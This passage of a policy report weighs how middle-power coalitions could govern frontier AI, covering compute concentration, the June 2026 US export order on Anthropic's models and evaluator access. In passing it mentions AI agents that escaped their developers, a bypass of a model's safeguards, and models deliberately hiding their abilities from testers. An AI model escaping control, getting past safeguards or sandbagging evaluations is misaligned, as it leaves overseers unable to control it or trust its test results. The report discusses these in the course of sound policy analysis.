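Each step would have its own published red line, so outsiders would know the penalties in advance. All members would act at once, which would make it harder for outsiders to single out one country for retaliation. As the group grew, trade with it would become more valuable. Conjecture and ControlAI hope that each superpower would eventually fear being the last one outside.

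Members could borrow verification articles from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI argues that an agreement can work without universal membership if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them, and access to cloud computing. But MIRI expects the United States and China to lead, and the United States could bring a coalition much of that control, while the EU and India could not. The draft also allows military action as a last resort, such as narrowly targeted airstrikes, and requires a review of any such action to prevent abuse.

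*The Closing Window* (2026) likewise assumes that restraint would start with a deal between the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. It warns that coordination will get harder if more countries develop advanced AI or if fewer states side clearly with one superpower. A middle-power bloc with its own frontier model would contribute to both problems.

Leicht credits Conjecture and ControlAI with being honest about how much pressure it would take to change American policy. He thinks their answer shows that a coalition couldn't do it, because its members would be threatening to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure, would have no way to back down gradually, and would each gain a great deal by defecting.

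Timing is another difficulty, because American or Chinese leaders who believed they were two to five years from superintelligence might accept enormous economic losses to get there first. The plan's designers say it includes self-defence for this reason, and that sanctions could at least slow the superpowers while members prepared to use force. This is not very convincing, since many likely members rely on the United States for defence and few would risk war with a nuclear power.

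They have conceded that their first version did not deal with American pressure on individual members, and have suggested very heavy penalties for defectors. But the remaining members would have to impose those penalties just when the coalition had become weaker, so the penalties would need to be self-enforcing too. Their stronger argument is that a government convinced of the danger would be hard to buy off. If its leaders expected superintelligence to end their country's independence or do worse, no trade deal would compensate them, but few governments have shown that degree of conviction.

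### Leicht's case against outside pressure

Leicht's objection also applies to moderate plans like LaForge and Orr's. He says that a market condition that forces a developer to change how it builds its models is a rule about development, whatever its legal form, and that the United States will not let other countries decide how its companies develop AI. He thinks such rules work best the first time, when few politicians are paying attention and mid-level officials can settle the details. The EU's data protection law became established this way. But AI is now a prominent political issue, and the American government watches closely for foreign rules that bind its companies.

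He calls the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice an effective tool, but expects developers to enlist the US government's help against any part of it that becomes a serious burden. He also doubts that the transparency it adds beyond what California's law requires was worth the effort.

Leicht also thinks pressure from abroad can do harm. American safety advocates have to defend themselves against accusations of importing European regulation, and groups that announce plans to constrain the United States from outside provoke more opposition to treaties in general. In middle powers, the same groups lose influence when they ask governments to use scarce bargaining power for the world's benefit. Leicht would rather they help those governments defend their people against criminals who use AI, and protect their economies if income moves from local workers to American companies. He accepts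 that middle powers might influence AI development later if they first became strong by pursuing their own interests.

Canada's retreat over its digital tax fits his account, and so does the number of governments that have signed statements without passing laws. But he was writing before the Commission could fine model providers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since answered its questions about their escaped agents. Answering required little of them, so it is weak evidence against him. The companies' own calls for mandatory rules complicate his account more, because a developer that wants regulation at home may not always ask Washington to fight it abroad. Still, Amodei addressed his November call for binding law to the US Congress.

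Leicht's argument is also much stronger against rules that interfere with development than against duties to report. A rule that holds back every new model for 60 days gives a company good reason to seek American help. A duty to report a serious breach within five days does not require the company to train or release anything differently, and OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome such a duty.

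## Where does the concentration of compute weaken these comparisons?

OpenAI can report a breach to Canberra or Brussels no matter where its computers are, but inspectors who want to check a training run have to go where the chips are, and most of the chips are in two countries that would probably not belong to the coalition. This concentration also affects the comparisons with precedents from other fields, because each precedent worked under a condition that its founders could rely on and that frontier AI doesn't always meet.

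### Conditions the founders could rely on

Both superpowers supported the IAEA because they already had nuclear weapons and wanted to stop other countries from getting them, so the strongest states were asking weaker ones to accept inspection. Smaller states that set up an AI agency would be asking the strongest states to accept inspection, and the United States and China have so far agreed only to talk to each other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a related objection, that governments have no shared view of AI's risks like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Belfield answered in 2024 that evaluations would supply the missing evidence. Evaluations and real break-ins have since supplied a good deal of it, but neither superpower has agreed to admit inspectors. The main obstacle now seems to be that they don't want to be inspected.

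Concentration also makes an AI agreement more fragile. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 with limited consequences, as *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes. The inspection system survived, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), but it had lost only one small country's facilities. If the United States left an AI agreement, inspectors could no longer monitor about three-quarters of the computing power in known GPU clusters.

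ABACC depended on Brazil and Argentina each worrying about the other's nuclear programme. Middle powers lack that shared concern because one another's AI developers are not their main worry. They could not easily trade inspections with a superpower either. If Canada opened its data centres to American inspectors in return for access to American ones, the United States would learn almost nothing it wanted to know.

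CERN's founders could share a machine without facing a rival many times larger. CERN nearly had one later, when the United States began a collider with a planned ring 87 kilometres around, against 27 for CERN's, and almost three times the collision energy. Congress cancelled it in 1993. Had it been built, European physicists could still have read its results in journals. A joint AI laboratory would face much larger rivals from the start, and those rivals keep their best methods secret. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading company-owned systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for public ones. If those rates continued, a public machine that started level with the largest private one would have about a sixth of its performance after five years.

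Airbus took seven years to bring out its first aircraft and could still sell it, because the standard it had to match changed slowly. Airliners today fly at about the same speed as those of the 1970s. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and a coalition orders enough chips to match the frontier but takes two years to build the cluster, the largest training runs will be 25 times bigger by the time it finishes. The standard probably changes more slowly for the factory and hospital systems that Brookings favours, because their buyers want to keep the same product for years.

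The medicines agencies relied on companies' need to sell in their markets, and AI developers mostly have the same need. Their customers are spread across more countries than their chips. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of its Claude models was outside the United States, although use is not the same as revenue. But since June 2026, AI evaluators have had to worry that a developer's home government would forbid it to send them a model to test, a worry European medicines regulators have not had about drug samples.

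### Inspecting a tenth of the chips

ECFR puts the American and Chinese share of supercomputing capacity at around 90%. Suppose that every other country joined a coalition and opened all its data centres to inspection. Stanford HAI's estimate of the world's AI compute was 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Combining the two figures mixes different measures, so the result is rough:

17.1 million × 0.10 ≈ 1.7 million chips open to inspectors

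17.1 million × 0.90 ≈ 15.4 million chips closed to them

A training run of 10^26 operations takes 30,000 H100s about 96 days. If the coalition required developers to pass an evaluation before such runs, they could still carry out about 513 of them at once outside its territory without one. The table gives the same calculation for higher limits and for a coalition that includes the United States, using Epoch AI's figure of 15% for China's share of compute.

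| Limit on a training run | H100s needed for 96 days | Runs that fit outside a coalition with neither superpower | Runs that fit in China if the United States joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 30,000 | 513 | 85 |
| 10^27 operations | 300,000 | 51 | 8 |
| 10^28 operations | 3 million | 5 | None in 96 days; one in about 113 days |

These figures are upper bounds, since the owners use most of their chips for other work and could not easily link them all. Even so, a coalition without the United States or China would have to set its limit at about 5 × 10^28 operations, 500 times California's threshold, before non-members lacked the compute for a forbidden run. American membership would help greatly, but China would still have enough compute for many runs at the lower limits.

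The coalition's chance of catching a violation is close to zero, not one in ten, for any firm that can rent chips in the United States or China, because a developer that wants to avoid inspection will train there. Members would mainly learn from the inspections whether they themselves were keeping the rule. The inspections would also cover American-owned data centres on members' territory, such as those in the Emirates.

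The coalition would have some information about large data centres outside its borders, because Epoch AI already tracks their construction from satellite images and permits. Such sources could show that a site has room for 30,000 chips, but not whether the chips were being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

The coalition's share of compute could also change. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls the American lead fragile, because grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition limit construction at home while Gulf states offer energy and capital. If more American projects moved to countries that admitted inspectors, the share of compute open to inspection would rise above the current tenth.

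This accounting problem applies to limits on training but not to tests, because a model trained in Texas gives the same answers to a tester in Helsinki. The tester only needs access to the model, but a host state can easily take that access away, as the United States showed in June 2026.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent a letter barring foreign nationals from access to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The ban led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone.

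The order took the legal form of a licence requirement. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, explains that Anthropic needed a licence before it exported or transferred the models, and that the department counted remote access by a foreign person as an export. The department relied on two provisions:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
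- The Export Administration Regulations let officials tell a particular company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Both uses were new. The department had not previously treated a model itself as a controlled item. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, as long as those users did not receive the underlying technology or code. Congress was considering a bill to give officials power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought officials lacked that power. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using the rule on foreign military intelligence to restrict all foreigners.

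The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the technique had exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it was reasonable to ask for written evidence before withdrawing a product that it said hundreds of millions of people could use.

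The effects abroad varied. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the US government after its developers in Canada lost access, according to SC Magazine UK. National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access* reports that some members of Project Glasswing kept an older version of Mythos. Anthropic lets organisations in this group use its strongest hacking models to fix their own software. The EU had negotiated for weeks to get Mythos. Anthropic offered it access in early June, but the order took the offer away days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

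Britain's AI Security Institute had examined both models before their release, a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute therefore kept what it had learned despite the order. But as worded, the order covered British government testers as well as customers, so the testers would have needed a licence to check whether Anthropic had fixed the reported flaw.

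On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a group of trusted partners and their foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approved users were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Legion had sued a week earlier, so the courts had little time to decide whether the order was lawful.

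The quick reversal suggests that one restraint on a host state is the harm that cutting off foreigners can do to its own companies and users. That restraint would be weaker if developers learned to check nationality. The University of Surrey advises other governments to negotiate guarantees of access with the US government instead of relying on contracts with companies. This might have helped the EU in June, although the guarantee would still come from the same government that issued the order.

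### What evaluators depend on

American officials could sometimes limit access to models without issuing an order. In late June, OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. In September, the requests began to affect evaluators directly.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute. The *Financial Times* reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute later wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model when it was released. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* adds that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. The EU's cybersecurity agency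 began testing the previous version, Mythos 5, in September.

Three weeks later OpenAI and Anthropic launched new models on the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the White House's cyber office had asked both companies not to share the models with the British institute until American testers had finished. A senior American official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Yet only weeks earlier, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either the American testers had finished testing Astra first, or the policy was less consistent than the official claimed.

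Britain regained its access through diplomacy. On 12 October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited talks with the US government and the developers, some of them held at a gathering King Charles hosted in Scotland. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

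Few countries could repeat this. Britain could offer its institute's overall capacity, which Miles Brundage, the audit proposal's lead author, thinks is greater than that of its American counterpart. Kenya's or Canada's institute would have less to offer. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects more restrictions and called any British strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". The October agreement so far suggests otherwise, but it is too recent to be strong evidence.

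Even an orderly American review could prevent other testers from examining a model before its release. In June the US government asked developers to submit models voluntarily for testing during the 30 days before a general release. If American testers used the whole period and shared nothing until they had finished, foreign institutes would receive the model on the same day as the public. A joint institution should therefore ask to test at the same time as the Americans.

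Testers need the developer's records as well as access to the model. A tester who finds a dangerous skill will want to know whether the developer has seen it too, and what else the model did during training. Even METR had to accept redactions in its report on Anthropic's research.

Evaluators also recruit from a small pool of people, most of whom work for developers. The British institute hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind to lead its research. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that checking a model's capabilities is fundamentally different from nuclear inspection, because an inspector can count centrifuges without matching the skill of the people who built them, whereas an evaluator has to be about as capable as the model. That seems too strong for many tests. The British institute found that an early version of Mythos completed a 32-step simulated attack on a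 computer network in three of ten attempts, and its staff did not need to be better hackers than Mythos to see that the attack had worked. The argument is stronger when a model might deliberately hide its abilities, or when no human expert can tell whether its answer is right.

### Fewer parties to watch

Concentration also makes some kinds of oversight easier. Belfield estimates that governments would need to watch only five to ten companies. The IAEA, by comparison, monitors more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. Belfield also compares the AI supply chain with the equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, controls because it has both civilian and military uses. Each type of equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

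Middle powers host some of the most important suppliers. Threatening to withhold supplies from the United States would be dangerous, but a coalition could ask these companies for records instead. For example, each H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so if the manufacturers reported selling 5 million stacks in a quarter, nobody could have made more than 1 million H100s from them. South Korea could require these figures from SK Hynix and Samsung, though it would have to estimate the output of Micron, which is American, and of Chinese manufacturers. Similar calculations for other chips would show roughly how much computing power exists, and a large gap between that total and the capacity of known data centres would be worth investigating.

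*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws a parallel with the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors monitor the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. Chips and memory are similarly ingredients of AI models. But someone who buys a monitored chemical uses it up, while the owner of a chip can train a harmless model one month and a forbidden one the next. A record of sales would show inspectors who could break a rule, but they would still have to find out whether anyone had.

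The coalition can set rules on market access without owning any compute. The EU hosts a small part of the world's AI chips, yet its AI Office can question OpenAI and Anthropic about models they trained in the United States. Writing to ten AI companies is also easier than writing to the thousands that make medicines or run ships.

The June order shows a possible limit even here. If giving a foreign person remote access to a model is an export, the US government could require a licence before a developer lets European officials test its model. A developer refused a licence would have to break American law, break European law or leave the European market. This depends on a novel reading of American law that a court might reject, and Washington has not used it against the AI Office. But a coalition that drafts a market-access condition should decide in advance what happens to a developer whose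 government forbids it to comply. The coalition could, for example, accept a British or American test report until the dispute is over.

### Open-weight models and cheaper training

Watching five to ten companies is useful only while dangerous abilities stay with them. Even a perfect limit on new frontier training runs would not affect models people had already downloaded. If the open-weight lag that Epoch AI measured stays the same, a hacking skill that first appears in a closed model will be available six to seven months later to anyone with enough chips to run an open one.

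That lag is short compared with the time a joint institution takes to report. The Network tested agents in July 2025, and its full report is dated 2026. The lag also gives a host state less reason to keep a model from allies, who need the time to repair their own systems. Chatham House's experts argue that tighter restrictions on valuable models or chips will not fully prevent their spread.

Cheaper training weakens the rules more slowly. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the central rate, two years bring three halvings:

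10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 operations

A developer would need 3,750 H100s for 96 days instead of 30,000. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the cost would fall from $104–208 million to $13–26 million. The smaller run would use fewer than the 5,000 chips in Scher and Thiergart's example, so inspectors could miss work at the end of the period that deserved their attention at the start. If the requirement halved every 14 months, the developer would still need about 9,100 chips.

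States could lower the limit every year to keep up, but they would then have to inspect more and more firms, so concentration would no longer save them much work. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make his proposals much less attractive. His scheme remains stronger at the frontier, because developers have mostly used more efficient methods to build more capable models, not to buy fewer chips. The newest dangers will therefore probably still appear first at a few very large companies, and rules based on compute could give governments several months to study them before they spread.

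Open-weight models also let evaluators work without permission, since no host state could have recalled the institutes' own copies in June. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further and argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. This is a fair point for testers, but criminals can run the same copies, and can do so before ten governments agree on a method.

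### Which models still fit

The table's ratings apply to a coalition that includes neither the United States nor China. They cover only the effect of concentrated compute, so a model that keeps its main condition may still face other problems.

| Model | Condition it relied on | Effect of concentration | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA inspections | Support from both superpowers | Weakened | About nine-tenths of capacity is in the two states that would have to admit inspectors |
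| ABACC's mutual inspections | Each side has something the other wants to check | Weakened | Members have few frontier projects to open to each other; the United States and China would fit better |
| Test-ban monitoring | Signals that cross borders | Strengthened for finding sites | Very large data centres are easy to see from space, though images don't show what the chips are doing |
| Export rules like those of the NPT | A limited number of suppliers | Strengthened | Many steps in chip-making have one to three firms, some of them in middle powers |
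| Medicines regulators | Companies need the market | Unaffected for models on sale; weakened before release | Customers are widely spread, but a host state can delay or block early access |
| Port inspections and certification of states | Foreign operators want to enter | Mostly unaffected | Members act on their own territory; the certification scheme still has to deal with an uncertified United States |
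| INPO | Companies fear each other's accidents | Weakened | Small developers need the largest ones to join, but the largest gain little from small members |
| CERN | No far larger rival | Weakened | Private clusters are much larger than public ones and have been growing faster |
| Airbus | A stable target | Weakened | The leaders' spending raises the cost of entry every year, though specialised products may change more slowly |
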